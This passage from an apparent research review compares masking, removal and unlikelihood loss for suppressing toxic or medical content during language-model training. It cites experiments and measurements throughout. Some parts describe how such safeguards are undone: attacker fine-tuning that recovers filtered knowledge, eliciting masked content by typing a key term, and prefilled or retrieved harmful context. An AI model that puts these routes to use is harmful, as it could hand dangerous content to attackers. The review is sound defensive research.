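The models often marked only part of an insult. Where annotators marked whole phrases such as "Bunch of cowards" and "Total rubbish", the models marked only "cowards" and "rubbish". In a three-word insult, they marked the first and last words but missed the political label in the middle. A mask built from this output would leave "Bunch of" in the loss, which would train the language model to start the phrase. It would also leave the political label in the loss, which would train the model to continue the insult after its first word. The annotators were also inconsistent, marking "sexist rubbish" as toxic in one post but leaving a string of harsher insults unmarked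 in another.

Ending the masked span too early teaches the model more about continuing harmful text. If the labeller stops at "idiot", the words "could ruin bread that badly" stay in the loss at full weight, so the model is trained to finish the insult. Masking the whole sentence avoids this, but the jeer after the full stop still counts towards the loss.

Li and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to label individual words. They first looked for words to which an uncensored model and its safety-trained version gave very different probabilities, then asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They rejected both methods after checking the results by hand. Instead, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence, which made up 33% of the words in the harmful responses. A loss mask based on this rule would still train the model on the remaining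 words of every harmful sentence, such as "of" and "with".

### Thresholds and plain errors

A stricter threshold would catch more elaborations, but also much more harmless text. Soldaini and colleagues' filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004. The stricter filter generally gave better models, but they chose the permissive one because they needed the tokens. The scores bunched near 0 and near 1. Clean-worded elaborations presumably score near 0, like ordinary prose, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch a great deal of harmless writing. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar loss when they filtered whole C4 documents by Perspective score, keeping 85% of them at a threshold of 0.2 and only 22% at 0.05. Masking that much text would be less wasteful than deleting it, but the model would still lose those training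 targets.

Strict thresholds also remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers can wrongly flag text that merely mentions certain groups, such as gay people, and text in African-American English. They found that filtering with these classifiers made their models worse at text about and by marginalised groups.

Other misses are mistakes. Saveski and colleagues tuned their threshold to balance precision and recall and got an F1 of 0.63 against human labels. The score rose to 0.73 on tweets where all the annotators agreed, so part of the error reflects disagreement about what counts as toxic. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two reputable classifiers can also give opposite results for the same text. Shankaran and Sharma cite a vulgar pun on a singer's name that scored 0.02 on Perspective API and 0.98 on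 the classifier they used. Word lists are cruder than classifiers. In C4, *What's In My Big Data?* found a toxic sentence in 5.75% of documents, while a list of offensive terms flagged 0.01%, partly because the makers of C4 had already filtered it with a similar list.

### Removing the documents that seem responsible

Better labelling might achieve less than these error rates suggest if a model also picks up the behaviour from other text. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tested whether developers can remove a behaviour by finding and deleting the training documents that produced it. They took a version of OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They then chose seven behaviours that fine-tuning had strengthened, including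 refusing harmful requests, heavy use of bold type, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute, using several methods ranging from a language-model judge to gradient-based estimates of influence. They deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Except for refusal, the targeted deletions mostly did no better than the random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model use it any less. The judge was told to look for indirect influences and ignore a document's topic, so it may have missed some obvious examples. The test on bold type avoids this problem because they stripped every bold marker from the training data, and the model still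 used bold in as many answers as before.

Their preferred explanation is that the earlier stages of training had already taught most of these behaviours, and fine-tuning only brought them out. Training on coding problems alone produced six of the seven to some degree, but did not increase refusal.

A control experiment shows that deletion works when the bad data is the only source of the misbehavior. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on this mixture makes a model misbehave beyond financial advice. For each method, they then deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked worst.

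| Method of choosing what to delete | Share of risky examples caught | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Catching more of the risky examples generally helped. But the gradient-based method caught slightly more than the method that compared activations and still left twice as much misbehaviour, so it evidently matters which examples a method misses as well as how many.

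Rosser and Lee deleted whole documents instead of masking passages, and the behaviours they studied are ways of answering an ordinary question, which is closer to entering a harmful passage than to continuing one. Their failed deletions don't show that text left beside a masked span is harmless, because a behaviour can survive deletion when several sources teach it. They do suggest that masking every elaboration might not be enough. Ordinary prose teaches a model to stay on the subject, so a model could continue a harmful theme without having trained on any harmful continuations.

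How much this limits masking probably depends on when the developer applies it. A model that has been through ordinary pretraining has already seen many insults along with the text that follows them, and masking during fine-tuning comes too late to prevent that. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of OLMo 3, which had seen less assistant-like text, targeted deletion worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about feelings. Masking from the start of pretraining is closer to the control experiment, at least for habits that come mainly from harmful text. In that case, the share of elaborations that the labeller catches should matter more.

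## Evidence from masking toxic text and authors' names

Few researchers have masked harmful text during training and then measured what the model writes. Wang and colleagues have done the most, with one experiment on toxic Reddit documents and another on the names of invented authors. Both give only indirect evidence on whether a model learns to continue harmful text from what follows a masked span, because they were not designed to test that. The experiment on authors' names is the more informative of the two, although it contains nothing harmful.

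### Training on toxic Reddit documents

Wang and colleagues began with OLMo 1B, a small open language model whose developers have released its training data, Dolma, and many intermediate versions. The developers had filtered the data for toxicity, so any new toxic behaviour would probably come from the experiment. Wang and colleagues took a version saved shortly before the end of pretraining and trained it for the remaining 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. They replaced some of the original documents with about 212 million tokens, roughly 5% of the total, of 2023 Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter.

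The experiment compared five models that differ in how training handled each of three groups of Reddit tokens, defined by the filter's sentence scores.

| Model | Not toxic (score below 0.0001, 97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (0.0001 to 0.99, 81M tokens) | Definitely toxic (above 0.99, 34M tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk Baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
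| Toxic Baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss |

The Control is the finished OLMo 1B, with no Reddit documents added. Wang and colleagues trained each of the other models three times, with a different selection of Reddit documents and a different order each time.

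Unlikelihood SLUNG uses a loss that lowers the probability of a flagged token. If the model gives the token a probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − p)

When a flagged token has a probability p of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. When p is 0.01, the loss is about 0.01. The gradient on the token's score equals p, so training pushes hardest against the flagged words the model is most likely to write and hardly at all against unlikely ones.

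Unlike masking, the unlikelihood loss trains the model's predictions inside the flagged sentence. After "Only an idiot", it would make the model less likely to predict "could", whereas a mask would not train that prediction. But an insult consists mostly of ordinary words. These are often the likeliest words in their contexts, so the loss can reduce their probability more strongly than that of the abusive word. Wang and colleagues found that penalising the possibly toxic sentences slightly degraded the model, so they applied the unlikelihood loss only to sentences scoring above 0.99.

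### Toxic output and recognition of toxicity

To measure toxic output, Wang and colleagues gave each model 2,000 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. They used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's last-layer hidden states. The comments came from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, with 8,000 used for training and another 2,000 for testing. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

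The Toxic Baseline produced significantly more toxic text than any other model. The Control produced the least but was also the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the Toxic Baseline, even though the Toxic Baseline had trained on every toxic sentence in full. Wang and colleagues describe the two SLUNG models as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

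This pattern held after Wang and colleagues instruction-tuned the models, training them further on 150,000 examples of instructions and good responses. Recognition improved in every model, and the SLUNG models still offered the best tradeoff.

Neither method harmed the model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was between 10.82 and 10.83 on unseen Dolma text for all four models trained on Reddit data. On unseen harmless Reddit text, it was 18.78 for the Control, 17.14 for Masked SLUNG, 17.19 for the Low-risk Baseline and 17.91 for Unlikelihood SLUNG, which improved on the Control about half as much as the other two did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unlikelihood loss pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general, including its harmless parts.

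They also varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, with one shorter run of 1 billion tokens for each setting. With more toxic text, recognition improved for both the Toxic Baseline and Masked SLUNG, but toxic output increased much less for Masked SLUNG. Unlikelihood SLUNG also offered a good tradeoff when there was little toxic text, but scaled less well.

The loss never rewarded the model for writing a flagged sentence, so the small increase for Masked SLUNG needs another explanation. One possible source is hostile text that came after flagged sentences but was not flagged itself. But the amount of ordinary Reddit text grew along with the toxic text, and Reddit's style may get worse scores than Dolma's in any context. The classifier must also have missed some openly toxic sentences, which would teach the model to start harmful text as well as continue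 it. With only one run per setting, some of the increase may be due to chance.

### The same sentences with and without toxic context

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Masked SLUNG and the Low-risk Baseline. Both apply the ordinary loss only to the Reddit sentences that scored below 0.0001. Wang and colleagues' published code includes a filtered dataset that matches their description of the Low-risk Baseline and contains the same Reddit documents with the toxic sentences removed. Only Masked SLUNG therefore had the toxic sentences in its context while learning to predict the low-scoring ones.

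The Low-risk Baseline, trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, recognised toxicity no better than the Control, while Masked SLUNG recognised it better than even the Toxic Baseline. Since the masked sentences had no loss of their own, the improvement must have come from predicting the text around them with the toxic sentences in context. This is good evidence that predicting the text after a masked passage trains a model to process that passage, as the gradient calculation implies. The Low-risk Baseline predicted unseen Reddit text almost as well as Masked SLUNG did, so its worse recognition of toxicity doesn't seem to come from training on documents left disjointed by the cuts.

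The comparison provides much less evidence about toxic output. Wang and colleagues report that both models produced less toxic text than the Toxic Baseline, but they do not discuss how the two differ from each other. The probe can't settle this either, because a model has to recognise an insult whether it has learned to expect mockery or a rebuke afterwards, and would score well on CivilComments in both cases.

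It isn't obvious which of the two models should write more toxic text in response to an ordinary prompt. Suppose the classifier doesn't flag the jeer in the baking thread. Masked SLUNG would learn to write it after an insult. In the Low-risk Baseline's copy of the thread, the insult is gone and the jeer comes straight after "It came out flat", so this model would learn to start mocking someone who has only posted a photograph of bread. An average over many kinds of prompt could hide a difference like this, because the models might do badly on different prompts.

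### The effect of the strict cutoff

Wang and colleagues masked much more than openly toxic text. For every token in the definitely toxic group, Masked SLUNG also masked about 2.4 tokens from the possibly toxic group, which includes sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. Many of the borderline sentences probably followed a more toxic one in the same document, and the mask would have removed them from the loss too.

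Wang and colleagues' setting therefore favours masking. A developer who masked only sentences above the 0.4 threshold that Soldaini and colleagues chose for Dolma would leave more of the hostile text that follows masked sentences in the loss, and might see more toxic output than Wang and colleagues did. The strict cutoff was practical because Reddit documents made up only 5% of the training data. Applying it to a whole corpus would remove far more training targets.

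Unlikelihood SLUNG kept the ordinary loss on every sentence scoring up to 0.99. It trained normally on 178 million Reddit tokens, 84% of the total, and many of them must have come after a definitely toxic sentence. It still achieved a good tradeoff between recognition and toxic output. This is some evidence against the worry that training on borderline text after toxic sentences makes a model much more toxic in general. But the unlikelihood loss also pushed the model away from toxic words, which could have offset whatever it learned from the borderline text. Masking only the definitely toxic sentences would separate the two effects, but none of the five models was trained that way.

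### Facts attached to masked names

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues masked the names of invented authors and also tested whether the model learned facts about those authors. The text came from TOFU, a question-and-answer dataset. Because the authors are invented, OLMo 1B could not have been trained on these facts before. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on only the answers, for three passes through the data.

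They then asked the model the questions, which typically name the author. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response was fully correct or at least contained some correct information not in the question. Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments against their own on only 15 responses. They also counted how often the model wrote the first or last name of any invented author.

| Model | Responses with an author's name | Fully correct | Partially correct |
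|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The formula for the ideal prediction helps explain why the model used names less. The results for correct answers are more relevant to harmful continuation. Masking the names preserved about 70% of the gain in fully correct answers from ordinary fine-tuning, and about 80% of the gain in partially correct ones.

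One training answer about Jaime Vasquez, an invented true crime writer, describes critics "praising his meticulous research, unique perspective" and sensitivity. The mask excluded his name from the loss, but not the praise that followed it. When Wang and colleagues asked what kind of reviews Vasquez's work had received, the model trained with masked names replied in nearly the same words that critics had praised his meticulous research and unique perspective. The original OLMo 1B made up a rating of 4.5 stars out of 5.

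The model could connect Vasquez with that praise because his name was in the context while the loss trained it to predict the praise. The name itself had no loss, so the connection must have come from training on the words after it. By contrast, an answer about another author, Evelyn Desmet, gives her parents' professions before her name. The model predicted the professions before it had read the name, so that answer could teach it little about which author they belong to.

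The same thing should happen with harmful text when a labeller flags a key phrase but not the text that follows. For example, a web page might name a restricted poison and explain in the next sentence how to get it. If a developer masks only the name, the model is still trained to give the explanation when the name is in its context, so a user can get the explanation by typing the name. The risk is probably greater for dangerous information like this than for abuse, because it is specific and the model might not learn it from any other document.

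The unlikelihood loss made the model less likely to write the names than masking did, but it did not weaken the connection. With the unlikelihood loss, 22.3% of the model's answers were fully correct, compared with 20.8% with masking, a difference well within the variation between runs. If a harmful phrase were penalised, the model would presumably also still learn how to continue it from the text that follows.

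The TOFU results probably overstate how much the model learned from the names as context. Fine-tuning on the answers also teaches a model what these answers tend to contain, such as praise from critics, which is sometimes enough to get a question right. Measuring this effect would require a model trained on the same answers with the names removed from the context, which Wang and colleagues do not report. But close matches like the one for Vasquez are hard to explain by guessing. It is less clear how well the result carries over to pretraining, where a model usually sees a passage once among billions of tokens and masked spans are often whole sentences.

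### Masking personal data

Kosireddy and Lucas imagined a company that trains an email assistant on its own correspondence and wants to keep employees' private details out of the assistant's output. Their signature and watermark experiments show that whether masking works depends on what comes after the masked text.

The signature came at the end of each email, so there was little or nothing after it for the loss to train on, and masking worked completely. In a version separate from the main experiment, with a single pass through the data, the model trained without a mask completed the signature 86% of the time when prompted with its opening, and the masked model never did.

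The watermark sentence came after the odd phrase and still counted toward the loss. After one training pass, the masked model responded to the phrase with the watermark 33% of the time, compared with 14% for the unmasked model. The masked model also produced the watermark more often after three passes, which makes sampling noise a somewhat less likely explanation, though each figure comes from only one trained model. Neither comparison suggests that masking a phrase weakens the model's tendency to produce what follows it.

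A model can also retain masked personal data that it never outputs. According to Yuan and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Kosireddy and Lucas found that the model's hidden states still encode the identity of masked tokens. Kosireddy and Lucas had cautioned in their first paper that others should test the method rigorously before anyone trusts it with private data.

### Separating toxic prompts from ordinary ones

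Wang and colleagues report one toxicity score per model, averaged over 2,000 prompts. They don't report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, so the score combines a model's tendency to start producing toxic text with its tendency to continue it.

RealToxicityPrompts makes this split easy because Gehman and colleagues published a toxicity score for each prompt. The 21,744 prompts that scored at least 0.5 count as toxic, and 77,272 count as non-toxic. If Wang and colleagues drew their 2,000 prompts at random, only about 440 would be toxic. A model's continuations of toxic prompts could then get considerably worse with little effect on its average score. If their mean toxicity rose by 0.1 and nothing else changed, the overall score would rise by only 0.022.

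Gehman and colleagues reported separate results for the two kinds of prompt, and the gap was large for all five models they tested. They also tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
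| Further training on toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Filter that blocks a list of offensive words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

Further training on non-toxic documents reduced the share in every column, but the improved model still wrote something toxic for 59% of toxic prompts, a higher share than the original GPT-2 had for non-toxic prompts. A developer who tested the improved model without a prompt would have measured 9%.

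The word filter is a useful comparison for masking because it sets the probability of listed words to zero whenever the model generates text. Masking those words everywhere in training could do no more than this to keep the model from producing them. With the filter, GPT-2 still responded to 81% of toxic prompts with text that Perspective API rated as toxic, using words that were not on the list. Masking could work better than the filter, since it also changes what the model learns about the sentences containing those words. But the result suggests that removing the worst words from a model's vocabulary does little to stop it from continuing in a hostile tone.

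*GLaM* (2021), which introduced a family of large language models, uses the dataset to plot how likely a continuation is to be toxic against how toxic the prompt was. The model's continuations followed the toxicity of the prompt closely, unlike the original human text. The same plot for Wang and colleagues' five models would show how likely each model is to start producing toxic text after a prompt with little toxicity, and how steeply its toxicity rises as prompts become more toxic. If the rise were steeper for Masked SLUNG than for the Low-risk Baseline, the most likely cause would be that Masked SLUNG had trained on sentences that followed toxic ones. Making the plot would require only the models' outputs and the prompt scores, with no new training.

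Greedy decoding could still hide part of the effect. If an insult makes mockery more likely but a harmless reply is still the most likely, the greedy output is harmless and the score doesn't change. For a related reason, Kosireddy and Lucas sampled from their models, citing earlier work in which greedy decoding missed memorised text that sampling found. Sampling several continuations of each toxic prompt, as Gehman and colleagues did, would be more sensitive.

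### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary only whether the tokens after a masked passage are in the loss and then prompt the model with harmful text. Some come close, such as the comparison in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, but that comparison varies the loss on the marker token, not on the text after it.

In related experiments, Yuan and colleagues used plausible wrong words only as context or only as targets. The model that saw them as context did worse on 95.1% of 19,531 held-out passages. So training on the text after a bad token can harm a model more than training on the token itself. However, both runs kept the loss on the following text, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted clean text.

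A direct test would train three models on the same documents, keeping the harmful spans in the input but masking them from the loss. The first model would keep the ordinary loss on the text after each span. The second would also have the next few sentences after each span masked. Because discarding training targets can itself change a model, the third would be a control, with the same number of extra tokens masked at random in unrelated text. The researchers would then prompt each model with harmful passages and sample several continuations of each. If the first model continued the harm more often than the other two, the text after the spans would be the likely cause.

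Such a test would take little compute by the standards of the field. Wang and colleagues used at most four GPUs per run, and no run took longer than 36 hours.

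## Masking harmful tokens compared with removing them from the context

Rathi and Radford compared masking with removal, which is close to the missing experiment of varying the loss on the text after a masked passage. Both methods drop the loss on flagged tokens, but under removal the model learns to predict the following text from placeholders instead of from the passage. If learning to predict the following text teaches a model about the passage before it, masking should leave the model with more of the unwanted knowledge than removal does.

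### Medicine as a stand-in

Dangerous capabilities appear only in models larger than Rathi and Radford had the resources to train, so they tried instead to suppress medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, physiology and disease, but leaves out psychiatry, wellness, public health and pregnancy, so much text that touches on illness stays in the loss.

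To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's hidden states into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. They took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and had language models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, which left 600. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. A token next to a medical one also counts if at least one of the features responds to it at all, and they repeated this step until no more tokens qualified.

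The spreading step is meant to catch whole phrases as well as keywords. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" may pass the strict test. The label can then spread to "the" and then to "insert", but only if some medical feature responds at least weakly to each. If none responds to "the", the label stops there and "insert" stays in the loss. This should find the edges of a passage better than the models that marked "cowards" but missed "Bunch of". However, "Then do the same on the other side" probably activates no medical feature, so it would stay in the loss even directly after a masked procedure.

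Running a model with 9 billion parameters over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a smaller classifier to imitate the labels. It uses the hidden states of two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, so it can judge a word like "virus" from the text on both sides. Dolma's filter can't do this because it scores each sentence alone. On unseen web text, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 and disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. Those labels also contain mistakes, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

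### How much medical knowledge each method left

Rathi and Radford measure the damage to medical ability as a compute slowdown. They estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. The largest model trained with removal did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7000 of the compute. Because larger models train on proportionally more text, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so a 7000-fold cut corresponds to an ordinary model of about 22 million parameters. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30×, equivalent to an ordinary model of about 330 million parameters.

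They also tested how easily an attacker could restore the knowledge. To do this, they fine-tuned the model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared each method with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which is applied after pretraining and pushes a model's hidden states on unwanted text towards a random vector.

| Result at 1.8 billion parameters | Document filtering | Masking | Removal |
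|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slowdown on medical text | About 30× | Shown on a graph, with no number given | Over 7000× |
| Fine-tuning needed to recover, relative to RMU | 1.5× | 3× | 13× |
| Refusals of health questions after refusal training | Also refused ordinary questions | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | Twice the unfiltered model's rate |

Removal therefore took more than four times as much fine-tuning to undo as masking. About the slowdown, Rathi and Radford say only that token-level filtering beat document filtering at every size, which suggests that masking slowed the model by more than 30×.

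A later study found a much smaller advantage for removal. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used removal as a baseline for their method, which trains a model against medical documents during pretraining. At about 1 billion parameters, the removal model needed fine-tuning on 0.23 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model, compared with 0.15 million for RMU and 0.10 million for document filtering. They applied RMU on top of document filtering, which may have made RMU harder to undo. But even compared with document filtering alone, removal needed only 2.2 times as much fine-tuning, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine. The two studies' models also differed in size and training algorithm.

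The absolute amounts of text are also small. An attacker would need about two novels' worth to bring the removal model's loss on medical papers back to normal. Glarou and Jaggi did not train a masked model, so the evidence for a gap between masking and removal comes only from Rathi and Radford.

### Why masking might leave more behind

The gap is what one would expect if masked models learn about flagged text from the words after it. The loss on later tokens still trains the hidden states at masked tokens, and in this experiment the later tokens were sometimes about health. For example, in the sentence "To lower your risk of diabetes, eat well and exercise," the labeller might flag "diabetes" but not the advice, because the definition of medicine excludes wellness. Masking would then train the model to give this advice after "diabetes", whereas with removal the model would see a placeholder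 instead of that word.

Some of the models' answers fit this explanation. Rathi and Radford printed responses to five randomly chosen health questions. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the masked model recommended a balanced diet and regular exercise for diabetes, without addressing the eyes. The removal model made general remarks about therapy and empathy. The masked model also connected lung cancer with smoking and called Covid a virus. However, it attributed botulism, a bacterial poisoning, to "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media", and five answers are very little evidence.

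The gap could also have arisen because removal left the model barely able to read medical words. Under removal, a word like "thrombus" enters the model's input only when the labeller misses it, so the model's representation of that word gets little training. The model will then have a high loss on any text containing "thrombus", and an attacker's fine-tuning has to teach it the vocabulary before the medical content. The masked model learned to read such words by using them throughout training to predict the text that follows, but this doesn't show that it learned to continue a medical passage. The slowdown and the fine-tuning test both depend on loss on medical text, so neither can distinguish reading medical words from continuing medical passages.

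The labeller's mistakes probably also do more damage under masking than under removal. Both methods still train the model to predict any medical token the labeller misses. If the labeller catches the name of a disease but misses the drug that treats it, masking trains the model to predict the drug with the disease in view, so the model can learn the connection. This is the same problem as the jeer in the baking thread. Removal hides the name of the disease from the model.

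Removal also breaks up the text that the developer wants to keep, because the model has to predict harmless words from incomplete sentences. If this explained most of the gap, removal should have harmed other subjects too. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable decline in general knowledge and only a slight one in biology. Glarou and Jaggi found more harm to biology. On multiple-choice biology questions, their removal model's loss on the correct answers was 1.01 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. It is hard to know how much of this came from the incomplete sentences and how much from removing flagged tokens that biology shares with medicine.

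The models' poor answers limit how much medicine the text after masked tokens can have taught them. Rathi and Radford tuned their largest models for chat, asked them common health questions and had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 judge the responses. Token-level filtering cut the rate of correct answers tenfold by one of their figures and up to twentyfold by another. Relevance and coherence fell three- to fourfold. On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They also misused medical words. Evidently, a masked model that could read more medicine still could not explain much of it.

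This may be because the flagged words usually contain the medical fact. A drug's name and the condition it treats are both medical terms, so a good labeller masks both, and the remaining words contain little medical information. Masking would miss more of the harmful content when the harmful part of the following text is in plain language.

### Teaching the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford also trained each chat model to answer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and other questions normally, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. The removal model refused health questions at twice the unfiltered model's rate, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

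Rathi and Radford attribute the easier refusals to the cue of unfamiliar words. Masking weakens that cue because the model still reads those words during training. The masked model's ordinary refusal rate is therefore some further evidence that masked tokens affect the model, although it doesn't show what the model would write after them.

This unfamiliarity becomes a drawback when a developer wants a model to refuse some questions in a subject and answer others. Small models trained with token filtering could recognise medicine about as well as unfiltered ones, but were substantially worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Lee and colleagues tested a finer distinction with their method of marking hazardous sentences and training on them in full. Their model refused 87.9% of hazardous biology questions and 30.1% of questions on virology, a neighbouring subject. A model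 given only refusal training refused 94.7% and 48.2%, respectively.

Keeping the knowledge therefore seems to help a model refuse selectively. But Lee and colleagues assume that the developer never releases the model's weights, and the case for removal is strongest when attackers can fine-tune the model. Removal can't stop a user from putting the missing material in the prompt, and Rathi and Radford recommend other safeguards alongside it.

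### How much the missed tokens teach

Rathi and Radford also simulated worse labellers by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels between medical and harmless, then training models of up to 521 million parameters using the altered labels. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 10% raised it to about 19%. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but had little effect when it was already high.

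The formula for the ideal prediction helps to explain this. Where every possible next token is medical, random misses cancel out of the formula, as random masking did. They affect only how much the model is trained towards the unfiltered prediction. Raising the miss rate from 1% to 2% doubles that training, but raising it from 40% to 41% barely changes it. The few medical tokens that a good labeller misses can therefore teach a model a surprising amount.

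Random errors are an imperfect model of the text that escapes a mask in practice. They would sometimes leave a rare drug name unmasked, whereas a real labeller is more likely to miss ordinary words with little medical content. But random errors leave each kind of token unmasked only some of the time. A labeller that can't recognise a continuation written in innocuous words would leave nearly every copy of it in the loss, and the model could learn it thoroughly.

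A developer can compensate for a poor labeller by flagging more text. In another masking experiment, Rathi and Radford lowered the classifier's threshold so that it caught more medical tokens but also flagged more harmless ones. This improved the tradeoff between medical and other knowledge as the models grew, because the larger ones could still learn harmless subjects from the remaining text. It also raised the loss on every subject, including the harmless ones.

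Masking was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it was used from the start. The ordinary training before that point amounts to missing a large number of harmful tokens, and later masking doesn't undo this.

### From medical knowledge to secrets, insults and dispositions

Keeping flagged text visible matters least when that text is an unguessable secret. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (*Surprise Masking*, 2026) masked stretches of code to which a public language model assigned low probability, but left them in the context. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on invented programming chats containing account numbers, passwords and similar values. An attacker who had roughly the first three quarters of a value could recover the rest for 66.3% of values after ordinary training and 2.3% after the strongest masking.

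Here the masked span includes the end of the secret, and the code after it doesn't reveal the secret, so the model has little chance to learn it from later text. Tyagi and colleagues also masked repeated copies of the secrets they detected, since an unmasked copy can still leak. For datasets meant for publication, they tested using the same labels to remove the labeled text, because readers of the data would otherwise see the secrets.

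Abuse differs from both secrets and medicine because insults consist mostly of common words. Removing "Only an idiot could ruin bread that badly" would not stop a model from understanding "idiot", "ruin" and "bread", which it would see in other documents. A model trained with removal could therefore still understand an insult in a prompt, so poor vocabulary would not explain a gap between masking and removal. The gap would then be better evidence of what a model learns from the text that follows an insult. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on toxic text. Wang and colleagues' Low-risk Baseline comes closest, but it deletes the toxic sentences without leaving a placeholder.

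Masking may also leave more behind in abusive text than the medical results suggest. Most unflagged tokens after a flagged medical phrase are ordinary words with little medical content, but the unflagged text after a flagged insult can itself be harmful mockery. If the flagged tokens were removed instead, the model would still learn to write the jeer about next week's loaf, but in a context full of placeholders, which users' prompts don't contain. It might then be less likely to jeer in response to a real insult. However, it would also get less practice at interpreting hostile messages, which masking is supposed to provide.

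Either method is less certain to work on a disposition, a general tendency such as flattery or deceit. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text that encourages misaligned behaviour. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. Rosser and Lee's failed deletions suggest a similar problem for behaviours. If a tendency comes from many ordinary documents, a labeller has no particular passage to flag, so the choice between masking and removal makes little difference.

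Removal would also break the method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, because the model would see the usual placeholder instead of the marker token and could not tell the marker from other removed text.

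## When a model that learned to continue harmful text will do so

A habit of continuing harmful text can affect users only when the model's context contains such text, whether the developer masked harmful tokens or removed them. The text gets there when a user pastes it in, a search tool retrieves it, an earlier turn of the conversation contains it, or the model drifts into writing it. Nobody appears to have measured the habit in any of these cases, so predictions about them are inferred from how the training works.

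### How harmful text gets into the context

A user might paste an abusive message and ask the model to classify it, translate it or draft a reply. Classifying and translating give the model little opportunity to continue the abuse, because the request determines most of the output. Drafting a reply is much closer to the training text. If a user asked for a reply to the insult about the bread, a model that had learned the jeer would be more likely to suggest something hostile. Someone with bad intentions could also exploit the model's habit of continuing harmful text. In the earlier example of the restricted poison, typing the masked name might be enough to get the unmasked explanation.

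An assistant with a search tool reads web pages that the user may never have seen, and some of them contain hostile comments or dangerous instructions. A habit of continuing such text should matter little when the model only summarises a page, but it matters more when the page is incomplete. If a page gives the first three steps of a dangerous procedure, a model trained on the text that usually follows such steps might supply the fourth.

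A model is probably most likely to continue harmful text that it wrote itself, because a second harmful reply elaborates on the first. Some interfaces let a user write the opening of the model's reply, which creates the same context even if the model would never have started the passage. When the user writes the abuse, the model's response depends more on what it learned from people's replies to abuse than on what it learned from elaborations.

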